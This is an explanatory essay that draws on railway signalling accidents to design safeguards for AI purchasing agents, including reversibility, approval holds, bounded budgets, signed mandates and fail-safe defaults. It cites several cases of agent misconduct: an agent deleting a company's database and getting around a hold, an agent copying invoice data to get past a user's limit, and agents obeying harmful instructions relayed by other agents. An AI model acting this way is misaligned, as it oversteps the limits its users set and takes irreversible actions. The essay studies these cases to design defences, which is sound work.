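A train collision can't be undone, so railways must intervene beforehand. With software, companies can instead make some actions reversible, as Railway's own account of the PocketOS deletion shows. Railway already kept data for 48 hours when a customer deleted it through the website, but deleted it at once when a program sent the command directly. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had used the direct route. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to both routes. An agent can now continue immediately after a deletion, while people have two days to reverse it.

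As at Rosslyn, there had been an earlier warning. Another customer lost data through the direct route on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support site. An employee replied that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions made through the website.

A period for undoing mistakes is useful only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. Staff would notice the loss of a company's main database within minutes, but they may not notice an order for ten times too many pumps until the pumps are delivered.

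### Where A2A lets an agent wait

A2A's two interrupted states, "input required" and "auth required", can leave time to step in before an irreversible action. If the supplier's agent moves the order to either state before confirming it, the order waits for an answer.

But the protocol doesn't require the agent to pause over a suspicious quantity. Even when an agent needs further credentials, a 2025 version of the A2A specification says it "SHOULD" use the "auth required" state, which is weaker than "MUST" in technical standards. An agent that has misunderstood the units may see no reason to ask. Some agents also work for a long time without asking anyone. In an experiment designed to let agents work alone, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing their drafts, and the logs recorded no permission requests.

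When an agent does pause to ask a question, software may answer instead of a person. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, passes the question to a function in the client's program. In the example in AG2's *Advanced* documentation, the function asks a person at a keyboard, but a developer could write one that replies automatically.

The purchasing agent may also learn about the order too late to stop it. Ghumare explains that, by default, its request returns an answer only when the task finishes or pauses. If the supplier's agent never pauses, the first answer is the confirmation, and trying to cancel a finished task produces an error. The irrigation company can avoid relying on the supplier by having its own ordering system hold each order before the purchasing agent can send it.

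### Is a delay worth the trouble?

Companies connect agents directly so that work doesn't have to wait for people. The employee has time for only a few of the 2,000 daily messages, so holding them all for review would bring back the relay that the company removed. People who get too many requests may also stop reviewing any of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, which some users do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

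This is a good objection to delaying every exchange, but not to delaying selected ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents were irreversible. Its own model classified the actions, and about half were in software engineering, so the share could be higher in purchasing. If 0.8% of the 2,000 messages needed review, the employee would spend about nine minutes on 16 messages, at 33 seconds each. If 5% did, she would spend 55 minutes on 100. Holding an order for an hour adds only 0.2% to a three-week delivery time, but a quotation that expires in ten minutes would need a faster review.

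The rules for choosing which actions to hold can be simple. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, taking into account how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports another approach in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which works freely inside an isolated area and is interrupted only when an action would reach outside it. The irrigation company could let its agent compare suppliers and draft orders, but hold each order for approval before it is placed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval requests also show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help the employee decide where to spend her time.

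A selective hold fails if the system misclassifies an action or the agent finds a way around the hold, as the PocketOS agent did. It can also fail when every step is harmless on its own. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send summary totals, and nothing else, to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history shows that the action breaks the user's instruction.

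Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks this history and can block an action without waiting for a person. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and for one agent it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43% to 5%. The purchasing department could have a similar problem with quantities. If the company reviews only orders for more than 100 pumps, ten orders for 50 pumps each would pass without a delay, so the system needs to count what the agent has already ordered.

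## Who may give permission, and how far it reaches

A limit of 100 pumps per order doesn't limit how many the purchasing agent can buy in total, though the company probably meant it to. A bounded permission specifies what its holder may do, up to what limit and how often, and something must stop the holder at that limit.

Permission is separate from identity (who is speaking) and correctness (whether the request is wise). The purchasing agent may prove that it belongs to the irrigation company but have no authority to buy a lorry. It may also have authority to buy 500 pumps when the company needs only 50.

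### One token for one stretch of track

On 10 September 1874, a mail train and an express met head-on on a single line near Norwich, and 25 people died. The trains were running late, so each driver needed written authority to go on. Both had it, because a telegraph clerk had sent a message before the responsible official signed it. Neither driver could tell from his own authority that the other driver had also been given one.

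A token prevents this by making the permission a physical object. The simplest token is a single staff marked with the name of the section, and only the driver who carries it may enter. This is safe but slow. In 1876 the chairman of one English railway blamed delays on having to wait for a man on a horse to fetch the staff from the other end.

After the Norwich accident, the engineer Edward Tyer developed electric machines that hold several tokens but release only one at a time. RAIB (2008) sets out how such machines work in its investigation of an incident at Aylesbury, north-west of London:

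1. The signaller at one end checks that the line is clear and asks the signaller at the other end to accept a train.
2. If the second signaller agrees, both operate their release switches together, and the first takes out a token.
3. Both machines lock, and neither releases another token until someone returns the first.
4. The driver carries the token over the line. Putting it into the machine at the far end unlocks both machines for the next train, in either direction.

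The machines ensure that only one token is out at a time, but not that the right train has it. At Aylesbury in May 2007, a supervisor saw the release indicator move, assumed it was for the train at his station and took out a token meant for another train. The train at his station did not enter the single line, because the signaller had kept the signal at danger.

A token in the machine also does not prove that the line is empty. That August, a worker returned the token while a locomotive was still standing on the single line. The driver of another train saw the locomotive and stopped in time.

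A crew can also hold a genuine token for the wrong track. At Abermule in Wales in 1921, the stationmaster handed a crew back the tablet they had just given up, which was for the section behind them. Neither he nor the crew read the name on it, and 17 people died in the collision that followed. The inquiry recommended connecting the signals to the tablet machines, so that a signal could not clear until the machine had released the correct tablet.

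### Two trains at one junction

At a junction, the interlocking checks every route in a similar way. A route is a list of track sections and required point positions. Two routes conflict if they share a section or need the same points in different positions.

Suppose a branch joins a main line, and trains from both need the section where the tracks meet.

1. At 10.00, software working from the timetable requests a route for the main-line train. The shared section is free, so the interlocking sets and locks the points and reserves the section.
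2. The radio block centre sends the train a movement authority that ends two kilometres beyond the junction.
3. At 10.01, a signaller requests a route for the branch train. The interlocking rejects the request because the other route has reserved the shared section. The branch train keeps its existing authority, which ends 100 metres before the junction.
4. At 10.03, the main-line train clears the section and the interlocking releases it. The signaller repeats the request, and this time it succeeds.

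An authority limits speed as well as distance. *Movement Authority (MA)*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives a legal definition that includes "supervision of speed", and ERA's *End of movement authority* places the limit at the end of the last section in the message. At the braking rate used earlier, the branch train may travel at 108 km/h when it is 900 metres from its limit, but at only 36 km/h at 100 metres. Its computer enforces these speeds even if the driver believes the junction is free.

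The interlocking would reject the 10.01 request whether it came from a trainee, a senior manager or the timetable software. It would also accept a safe request that may be a poor decision, such as sending an empty goods train ahead of a late express on the branch. Trains can make conflicting requests too. On the Cambrian lines, a train's request for track already assigned to another train triggered the restart.

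### The conflict that the backup computer did not know about

An interlocking can reject only the conflicts it has on record. On 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's MTR Corporation was rehearsing a computer failure on the Tsuen Wan metro line, with 34 trains running under a new signalling system. At 2.44 am a train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another leaving at 31 km/h, on a crossover between the two tracks. One driver had pressed his emergency stop button, but too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

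The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) traced the collision to the backup computer. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) describes three computers for each part of the line. The first controlled the trains, and the second stayed synchronised with it so it could take over at once. The third was for the rare case in which both failed. It received only some of their data, because a full copy could have carried the same fault into all three.

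The designers withheld six kinds of data from the third computer, including the "conflict zones", places that only one train may occupy at a time. After taking over, the computer was supposed to rebuild them by combining reports from trackside equipment with data it already held. According to a paper for LegCo, Hong Kong's legislature, the contractor found in June 2017 that the program did not follow this design, and changed the program in July. Because of an error in the new code, the program never ran the routine that combined the data.

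When the rehearsal switched control to the third computer, that computer had no conflict zone in memory for the crossover at Central, so it let both trains onto the track. In effect, it treated a missing record as proof that no conflict existed. If it had rejected every route over a crossover until it had rebuilt the record, the trains would have stopped instead of colliding.

The case also shows a drawback of the independence that the Cambrian system lacked. Withholding data from the third computer protected it from the others' faults, but also removed the record of which movements conflicted. The design documents listed other data that the third computer would not receive, but they did not mention conflict zones. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests fully simulated conflicting routes with that computer in charge.

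Permission for the rehearsal was unclear too. An independent safety assessor had warned in February and again in early March that the risk of an unsafe incident from hidden software faults was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the system's opening but continued the rehearsals, and EMSD's experts found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop them. One of these experts, the railway safety consultancy TPD System Asia, also found that people had misread a PowerPoint briefing as authorisation for the rehearsal.

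EMSD said that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor. The new system entered service on 15 March 2026 after about 18 months of further track tests, with the old signalling kept temporarily as a backup, according to The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15*. The first day's problems were minor, such as trains stopping slightly out of position, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026).

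### How a limit changes along a chain

A permission can also lose its limit as people pass it on. On a small tourist railway in Kent, a driver may enter a single line with a paper ticket instead of the tablet, but only if the tablet is at the station and the driver has seen it. *Serious operating irregularity at Romney Sands, 28 August 2019* (2019) traces one such permission through four people. The controller decided a train should take a ticket and told a signaller. The signaller telephoned the station and reached a trainee on his second day of learning the system. The trainee did not fully understand the message and wrote out a ticket.

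After a cheerful conversation on the platform, the trainee, the stationmaster and the driver all concluded that the train they were waiting for was no longer coming. The driver left with the ticket and met that train on the single line, where the two trains stopped 316 metres apart. As the instruction to issue a ticket passed from person to person, the condition that the tablet be present was lost.

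Suppose the employee at the irrigation company lets the purchasing agent spend up to €100,000, and that agent delegates the work to two buying agents, one for each supplier.

| Handoff | Message | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to purchasing agent | "Buy 500 pumps. Spend at most €100,000 in total, including delivery." | Complete |
| Purchasing agent to each buying agent | "Buy pumps. The budget is €100,000." | Widened: together they can spend €200,000, and delivery may come on top |
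| First buying agent to first supplier's agent | "We need 250 pumps by 1 March." | Dropped |
| Second buying agent to second supplier's agent | "We have approval for €100,000." | Passed on, but without saying what it covers |
| Second supplier's agent to a haulage firm's agent | "The customer has approved €100,000." | Misread as a budget for transport |

Each message looks reasonable by itself. The first buying agent had a good reason to leave out the limit, since including it would have revealed to the supplier the most the company would pay. A limit that has to stay secret from the other side can't be included in the order, so the company has to enforce it before it sends the order.

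If an agent has a budget *B*, has already spent *s* and gives its helpers budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the helpers' budgets must add up to no more than *B* − *s*. The purchasing agent broke this rule by giving the whole amount to both helpers. Long chains make such errors more likely. If each handoff preserves the limit 95% of the time, independently of the others, the limit will remain intact after four handoffs about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

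Some rural railways in Britain send tokens to trains by radio. A train on these lines cannot pass its token to another train, and the control centre has to recover the token before issuing a new one. Agents could work similarly if each helper had to get its share of the budget from the company's ordering system, which would subtract that share from the total.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can protect a limit from alteration, but they prove little else. To sign an agent card, the supplier's software puts the card into a standard form and uses a secret key to compute a signature from it. The buyer's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A changed card fails the check, even if an attacker has copied a trusted supplier's card and altered only the address where buyers send their orders.

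As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that the card is intact. The buyer must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A valid card can also advertise a skill that the agent performs badly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

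A2A's "auth required" state is only a request for authorisation, and the specification forbids agents to treat it as permission for anything. A credential supplied during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read credentials passed along it. Knowing a task's identifier should not give access to the task either. A railway token is different, because holding it is the authority.

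A2A leaves payment authorisation to other protocols, such as the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025. The Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. In the announced version, a cart mandate records the exact items and price that a user approves at the time of purchase. An intent mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent will make when the user is absent. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

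| | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Nobody has changed the card since the holder of the key signed it | That the key's holder is trustworthy or the agent is competent |
| "Auth required" state | The agent has paused and asked for something | That anyone has approved anything |
| Signed mandate | The holder of the user's key approved these terms | That the user understood them or the purchase is wise |

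If the employee signs a cart mandate for "500 units", nobody can change it to 5,000 without invalidating the signature, but if the supplier counts in crates of ten, she has still signed for 5,000 pumps. Software can also copy a signed file, and each copy carries a valid signature. To stop two agents from spending the same €100,000, the payment system has to record how much of the mandate they have used, much as the token machines track whether a token is out.

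### Instructions from another agent

A limit set only in an agent's instructions lasts only as long as the model follows them, and models may give too much weight to messages from other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models harmful instructions directly, inside a document and through another agent. Some models that resisted an instruction in the first two cases carried it out when another agent sent it.

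*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports a related weakness. Harmful content from outside could lead a group of agents to take actions that its members refused when tested individually. An agent that reads a document may pass on the contents as a report or a request, and the next agent may then trust them more than it would have trusted the document.

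One likely reason is that developers train models to follow their users and to be wary of instructions in documents, while a message from another agent doesn't clearly count as either. A2A gives such a message the role "user" when it comes from the agent that requested the work. Both studies set out to make agents fail, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary business. The models they tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be more resistant.

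It would be enough for the receiving company to treat every instruction from another agent as a request. The supplier's agent may ask for a €20,000 deposit, but the request should not raise the purchasing agent's limit, however convincing it is. Training agents to refuse all instructions from other agents would not solve the problem, because a supplier's agent has to accept orders.

### Limits outside the model

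After the incident at Romney Sands, the railway put its blank tickets in boxes that open only with a key attached to the tablet. A trainee who misunderstands a telephone call can no longer issue a ticket without the tablet. The irrigation company could do much the same by keeping its payment credentials in the ordering system, out of the agents' reach. Reid and colleagues write that such a check could go in the software around the model, which turns the model's output into actions and can require approval first.

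The check has to reserve money the way an interlocking reserves track. Suppose both buying agents request €60,000 at the same moment. If the system compares each request with the €100,000 limit before recording either, it approves both, for a total of €120,000. If it reserves the first €60,000 before considering the second request, only €40,000 is left, so it rejects the second. As long as no agent can edit the limit, messages between the agents can't change this result.

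The company can enforce such limits only on its own side. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work in an environment shared with others. The irrigation company can cap its payments, but it can't stop the supplier's agent from telling a subcontractor how badly the company needs the pumps.

The main difficulty is that many permissions cannot be written as exact rules. Railway engineers can list every conflict at a junction, since 20 routes make 20 × 19 / 2, or 190, pairs to check. But the employee might want to say, "If that pump is out of stock, buy a reasonable substitute." Even if she specifies the voltage, flow rate and maximum price, the agent may find a pump that meets all three but has the wrong connector. A stricter rule, such as "this model only", would prevent that mistake but could leave a customer's field without water when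 a suitable alternative was available.

The company could ask another language model to judge whether a substitute is reasonable, but that model could misunderstand the request or a persuasive message could mislead it, just as with the purchasing agent. The company has firmer control if it lets the agent choose the substitute within an exact spending limit enforced by software. The agent may still waste the money, but it cannot exceed the limit. An instruction such as "tell the supplier only what it needs to know" contains no amount for software to cap, so the company still depends on how the model interprets it.

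## What the system does when communication fails

Enforcing even an exact limit depends on messages that may not arrive. Suppose the irrigation company's ordering system queries the bank for how much of the €100,000 is left and gets no reply. If the system is set to assume that the full amount is left, it will approve the next order regardless of what the agents have already bought. If it is set to assume that nothing is left, it will refuse the order, and the pumps may arrive late.

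A fail-safe system goes to a known safe state, in this case refusal, when a part breaks or communication stops. A wrong-side failure leaves a system less protected while it appears to work, as happened at Fort Totten when the track circuit failed to detect a stationary train.

A system can be fail-safe without being reliable or fault-tolerant. A reliable system seldom fails, and a fault-tolerant one keeps working after a fault, usually because a spare part takes over. A signal lamp that lasts twenty years is reliable, and a lamp with a second filament is fault-tolerant. If both filaments burn out, safety depends on what drivers do at a dark signal. British Rail's rule book required them to treat it as red, according to *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989).

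### How a missing current turns a signal red

The track circuit applies the same rule automatically. It uses an electrical relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet and unrelated to the human relays discussed so far.

1. A power supply sends a current along one rail, through the relay and back along the other rail.
2. While this current flows, the electromagnet holds the relay's contacts together. A second current passes through the contacts and allows the signal to show green or yellow.
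3. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes that easier path, and the relay loses its supply.
4. The contacts fall open and cut off the second current, and the signal turns red. It can clear again only when the train has left and the first current returns.

| Situation | Signal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Track clear, everything working | Green or yellow | Trains run |
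| Train on the track | Red | The next train waits |
| Broken wire or power cut | Red | The next train waits for no reason |
| Stray current replaces the missing one | Green or yellow | The next train may hit the one ahead |

The circuit cannot distinguish a train from a broken wire, but this is safe because both turn the signal red. A broken wire occasionally causes a needless delay. The design is weakest against stray current, because it protects against a missing current but not a false one.

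Railways also apply the principle to drivers. A vigilance device sounds a warning in the cab at intervals, often about once a minute, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a pedal or button within a few seconds, so the train stops if the driver has collapsed. But a driver may respond to a warning and still miss a signal, as happened at Ladbroke Grove.

Permission sent by radio can lapse too. An ETCS Level 2 train that loses contact still holds its last movement authority and has to stop where that authority ends. The interlocking has reserved the track up to that point, so the train can usually continue safely for a while. But if a signaller learns of a landslip ahead, the warning can't reach the train. Railways can therefore make a train brake early if it has received no valid message for a set time. Each railway chooses the time, and some may choose not to make trains brake early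 at all.

### A loose wire at Clapham Junction

On 27 November 1988, a technician rewired a signal near Clapham Junction in south London so that its circuit passed through an additional relay. The relay would turn the signal red when a train was on the track just beyond it. He should have removed the old wire, which bypassed the relay, but he disconnected only one end and pushed it aside without cutting it back. Nobody found the mistake in testing. Two weeks later, he was changing a neighbouring relay when the loose end moved and touched its old terminal. Current could then reach the signal even when the new relay was open.

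The next track circuit along the line also controlled the signal, and that circuit worked. A train therefore went undetected as it passed the signal, until it reached the next circuit. While trains were far apart, no driver would see a wrong signal. On the morning of 12 December, traffic grew from five trains in the half-hour after 6.10 to twelve in the half-hour before 8.10.

The driver of the last of these trains, from Basingstoke, was about 30 yards from the signal when it changed from green to red. He couldn't stop before it, and the rules required him to report the incident, so he stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. He trusted that the signal behind him was red, but his train was standing on the faulty circuit. A crowded train from the south coast came round the curve and hit his train at about 35 mph, then struck an empty train on the next track. Thirty-five people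 died and nearly 500 were injured.

Four earlier drivers remembered the preceding signal changing unexpectedly or showing yellow out of sequence, and all assumed the signalman had a reason. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that none of them had seen anything the rules required them to report. He also doubted that a report would have prevented the accident. The indications in the signal box were correct, so the signalman would probably have suspected a harmless fault. When the Basingstoke driver telephoned, the signalman told him that nothing seemed to be wrong.

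A driver could still notice a train in the way. After the collision, the same signal showed yellow to the next train, but its driver saw the danger ahead and stopped 60 yards short.

Engineers can make a false green less likely by having the relay interrupt both the positive and the negative side of the circuit, so that one stray wire cannot cause one by itself. This safeguard still depends on people installing the wiring correctly. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found similar failings in the work that led to a later accident, and expressed concern that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

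### A false green near Wenzhou

Software can also produce a false green. On the evening of 23 July 2011, during a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, a fuse failed in the signalling equipment near Wenzhou in eastern China. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the official report, a signal wrongly showed green, and the failure seems to have stopped a track circuit from detecting trains. A technician found three other faulty signals but missed that one.

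The dispatcher told the driver of train D3115 to pass any red signals by sight, at less than 20 km/h. The faulty signalling then stopped the train, and it stood for more than seven minutes while the driver tried to override the protection system. He couldn't reach the dispatcher by radio, and the control centre's display showed the track as clear, so the dispatcher sent another train, D301, after it. When D3115 moved into the next track circuit, it reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to warn the driver of D301, but the trains collided less than a minute later. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172 (Han, 2012).

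The protection system on D3115 stopped the train when the signalling became unreliable, but the equipment behind it still let another train approach. *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System* (Cai and Wu, 2013) cites the official report's finding that the software did not correctly apply fail-safe measures in abnormal conditions. According to Han, the railway ministry had allowed the control system to be installed before it was sufficiently tested.

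D3115's driver knew that he had stopped and that the signals were faulty, but he had no way to tell the dispatcher. D301's driver saw the tail lights only at the last moment. He braked from about 180 km/h to about 100, according to Xinhua's *惨剧，如何突破三道防线发生的？* (2011), an early news report that based the lower speed on passengers' impressions. Even at 1 metre per second squared, twice the braking rate used earlier, stopping from 180 km/h takes 1.25 kilometres. He is unlikely to have seen tail lights that far away at night in a storm.

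Stopping is safe for a train only if the train behind it also stops. At Fort Totten and Clapham, a moving train hit one that had stopped, and at Wenzhou, a moving train hit one that had only just started again.

### A remembered direction in Yokohama

The Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, runs trains with no staff on board. On 1 June 2019, a train due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita went the wrong way and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021).

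Two wires set the motors' direction. Current in the F wire meant outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and current in the R wire meant inbound. If neither wire carried current, the motor controller used the last direction it had stored.

1. Less than an hour before the accident, the F wire broke on an outbound trip, after its insulation had worn through against a steel edge. The controller remembered "outbound", so the train carried on normally.
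2. For the return trip, the R wire carried a current as usual, and the controller changed its memory to "inbound".
3. At Shin-Sugita, the control system ordered the train to go outbound. The current in the R wire stopped, but the broken F wire could not replace it. The controller kept "inbound" and drove the train into the buffer.

The line's older trains had no such memory. A broken wire would have left their motors without a direction, and the trains would not have moved. The newer trains did brake if they lost the signal that controlled their speed, so their designers had applied the fail-safe principle to speed but not to direction.

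Equipment on the ground checked the direction before departure, but it relied on a different wire, which selected the leading cab and was working. The designers had first planned to check the F and R wires, but changed the plan because the check would have reported an error whenever a train stopped slightly too far along a platform and had to creep back. Another function was supposed to detect a train running backwards by comparing its movement with the direction indicated by the F and R wires, but neither wire carried current, so there was no direction to compare it with. On six other operators' driverless lines, the equipment compared several signals and kept the train still if they disagreed.

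This is the case in which a driver would have been most useful. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that railways expect the crew of a staffed train to notice such a fault and make an emergency stop. The train travelled 24.5 metres and hit the buffer at about 25 km/h (6.9 metres per second). If it accelerated steadily, its acceleration was 6.9²/(2 × 24.5), or about 1 metre per second squared. To stop in time with equally strong braking, a driver would have had to start braking in the first half of that distance, which the train covered in about five seconds. That is not long, but a driver would notice a train moving backwards much more easily than a green signal that should be red.

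An agent could make the same mistake as the motor controller. A purchasing agent that falls back on its last instruction will order from the old supplier if it never receives the message that the company has switched.

### Half an order

A stopped train is safe once the signals behind it are red, but a purchasing agent that stops may leave more unresolved, because the supplier, the bank and the haulage firm carry on without it.

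Suppose the purchasing agent has paid €100,000 for 500 pumps, and the connection fails before the supplier's agent confirms delivery. The purchasing agent doesn't know whether the supplier has the order.

| Response | If the supplier has the order | If the supplier never received it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and wait | The pumps arrive | The company has paid, and no pumps are coming |
| Continue by sending the order again | 1,000 pumps may arrive, with a second bill | The order goes through |
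| Undo by cancelling and asking for the money back | The company loses pumps it needs | The company may recover its money but still needs pumps |

Halting is the best immediate response because the agent can still choose either of the other responses later. It cannot halt permanently, since in one of the two cases the company would wait indefinitely. While the agent makes no new commitments, someone has to find out what the supplier knows, perhaps by telephone. A unique order number would also make it safer to resend the order, if the supplier's system ignores repeated numbers.

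More confirmations can make the uncertainty small but can't remove it. Whoever sends the last message can't know that it arrived, so the sender must be prepared to act the same way if it didn't arrive. The plan would then work equally well without that message, and the same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages are left. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must agree on when to attack but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Train control avoids the problem because it doesn't require both sides to be certain. The radio block centre keeps the track reserved even if it doesn't know whether the train received its authority.

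### What cancelling a task does

To cancel an order under A2A, the purchasing agent sends a request with the task's identifier. The supplier's agent has to try to cancel the task, but it may fail because the task has already finished or is at a stage where the agent can't stop it.

If the request succeeds, the task moves to the "canceled" state. This tells the company that the supplier's agent has stopped working on it, but not whether the supplier will return the €100,000 or whether anyone has taken the pumps off the lorry.

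Work that the supplier's agent has already passed on is harder to stop. Suppose the supplier's agent has asked a haulage firm's agent to collect the pumps. That is a separate task with its own identifier, and the purchasing agent may not know it exists. The supplier's agent can send the haulage firm's agent a cancellation, but A2A leaves that to the supplier, and the reply may be that the lorry has left. The order could then be marked "canceled" while the 500 pumps are still being delivered. The company could reduce this risk by contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to report a cancellation only after its subcontractors have confirmed theirs.

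Cancelling also requires a working connection, so a company that relies on cancellation to stop its agents can't stop them when communication fails.

### Permission that runs out

A permission with an expiry time ends without a further message. If the order is valid only until five o'clock, and the supplier's agent has to check the time before accepting it, a delayed copy that arrives at six has no effect. This works only if the two companies' clocks agree reasonably well and the supplier's system enforces the deadline.

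For continuous work, the company can give its agent a short-lived permission and keep renewing it. Suppose the agent may place orders worth up to €5,000 a minute, and the ordering system sends a renewal every minute. If each permission lasts one minute, the agent can commit at most €5,000 after contact fails, but a single lost renewal stops it. If 1% of the 1,440 daily renewals are lost, the agent stops needlessly about 14 times a day.

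If permissions last three minutes, the agent stops only when three renewals in a row are lost. If losses are independent, this happens about 1,440 × 0.01³, or 0.0014, times a day, or about once every two years. The most the agent can commit after losing contact rises to €15,000. Real connections tend to lose several messages together, so stops would be more frequent, but a small increase in exposure can still prevent most of them.

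The renewal has to depend on what the company wants to know. On the Cambrian lines, both communication links worked while the program thread between them had stopped. A renewal that only shows a server is switched on would continue through a similar fault. A more useful renewal would require the ordering system to check first that its spending records were up to date and that a manager was available. Asking the manager to press a button every minute would probably recreate the problem of the copying clerk.

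The payment system must also refuse an expired permission, because an instruction to the agent would not enforce the deadline.

### Undoing and refusing

Expiry can prevent further payments but can't reverse one already made. To counteract completed steps, developers use compensating transactions. They define one for each step in advance, such as a cancellation for a booking or a refund for a payment. If the order fails partway through, software runs the compensating transaction for every completed step, starting with the most recent.

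A compensating transaction is a new action that can itself fail. The supplier may refuse the refund or charge for restocking. The risk is smaller if the agent reserves the pumps and books the lorry before it pays, because a failure at either step then leaves only bookings to cancel. The company could also place the money with a third party that releases it on delivery. If the connection were lost, the money would stay where neither company could spend it, much as a reserved section of track stays closed to other trains.

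Default refusal is closer to the track circuit. The ordering system refuses to act unless it has current evidence for every condition. Suppose the stock database fails to respond, and the purchasing software records the missing number as zero. It would treat the company as having no pumps and order 500 more, which would be a wrong-side failure. If it records the number as "unknown", it places no order. Language models especially need this protection, because a model that receives no stock figure may make up a plausible one. Ordinary software should therefore refuse the order before it leaves the company.

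Refusal does not help if the evidence is present but wrong. A leftover approval from an earlier order could act like the old wire at Clapham and let a new order through without review. Tying each approval to a single order number and deleting it after use would prevent this failure, but somebody still has to test that it works.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping can also be dangerous. If a broken wire stops a metro train between stations, the train may be safe from collision, but its passengers may be stranded in a hot tunnel, and some may climb out onto an electrified track. If the train is on fire, the tunnel may be the worst place to stop. British Rail's rules required drivers to stop at once if they saw a danger to their train, but to avoid stopping where the emergency would be hard to deal with, according to Hidden.

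Needless stops also make people less willing to keep protection switched on. Reliability problems similarly led Renfe to run the Santiago train without ETCS. A company whose purchasing agent halts 14 times a day would probably lengthen the permissions or remove them. In a drought, a halted order might cause a farmer to lose a crop.

This is a strong objection to making every system stop whenever a message is missing, but designers can choose a different safe state for each task.

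| Task | Response when messages stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for quotations | Drop the request | The agent can ask again |
| Ordering pumps, before payment | Hold the order and tell the employee | Little is lost by waiting a few hours |
| Ordering pumps, after payment | Make no new payments and contact the supplier another way | Waiting alone may leave the company without pumps or money |
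| Watering a field | Keep to yesterday's schedule for one day, then call a person | Dry crops may suffer before the connection returns |

When communication fails, the irrigation system repeats its last watering schedule for up to one day. The motor controller in Yokohama also repeated its last instruction, which failed because a train at a terminus always has to change direction. The rule is reasonable for watering a field because yesterday's schedule is probably still about right. The one-day limit also matters, since the motor controller kept its last instruction indefinitely.

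The safe response to a lost connection can change during a single task, as it does when the company pays for the pumps. Railway engineers can plan for such changes in advance because a train has a limited set of movements. An agent that writes its own plans may stop at a point that nobody considered. The company can reduce that risk by deciding where the agent may pause, instead of listing everywhere it might fail. A metro can hold a train at a station until it has room to reach the next one without stopping in the tunnel. Similarly, the ordering system could withhold the payment until the supplier has confirmed the order, the lorry is booked and the employee is available to deal with a failure.

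## What happens to the person left to supervise

To deal with a failure, the employee must be available and paying attention, so that she is looking at the right information when something goes wrong. She also needs to understand what the agents are doing and what they should be doing, and to have enough skill to correct the work or take it over. She needs authority to act, which means that the company's rules and software let her stop an order and that nobody penalises her for stopping one that turns out to be fine.

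A person can meet some of these requirements and not others. The trainee at Romney Sands had the authority to issue a ticket but didn't understand when he should. Automation usually leaves a supervisor's formal authority intact, but it changes her daily work, which the other three requirements depend on.

### How the driver's job changed

| Arrangement | What the driver mainly does | When the driver practises braking |
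|---|---|---|
| Lineside signals | Reads signals, recalls the route and decides when to brake | At every stop |
| ETCS Level 2 | Keeps the train below the speed on the display | At every stop, with the limit displayed |
| Automatic driving with a driver on board (grade 2) | Closes the doors, watches the equipment and the track, and takes over in a failure | Only when driving by hand |
| Remote operation | Watches trains from a control room and drives one by camera if necessary | Only when driving remotely |

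Even a cab display changes where drivers look. Naghiyev (2017), in *Human factors of train driving with incab control and automation technology*, tracked British drivers' eye movements on their normal timetabled routes. Conventional drivers typically watched the track, while ETCS drivers looked more at the speed information in the cab. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe driving under ETCS without lineside signals as essentially monitoring a technical system.

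A driver in a control room also loses the sound and vibration that drivers use to judge a train's condition. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced remote drivers moved a train between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, among ordinary traffic and at up to 125 km/h. The equipment worked well, with no noticeable extra delay compared with a simpler remote-driving system. This result is encouraging about the connection, but the trial doesn't show how well a remote driver would notice a fault after hours of watching trains that needed no help.

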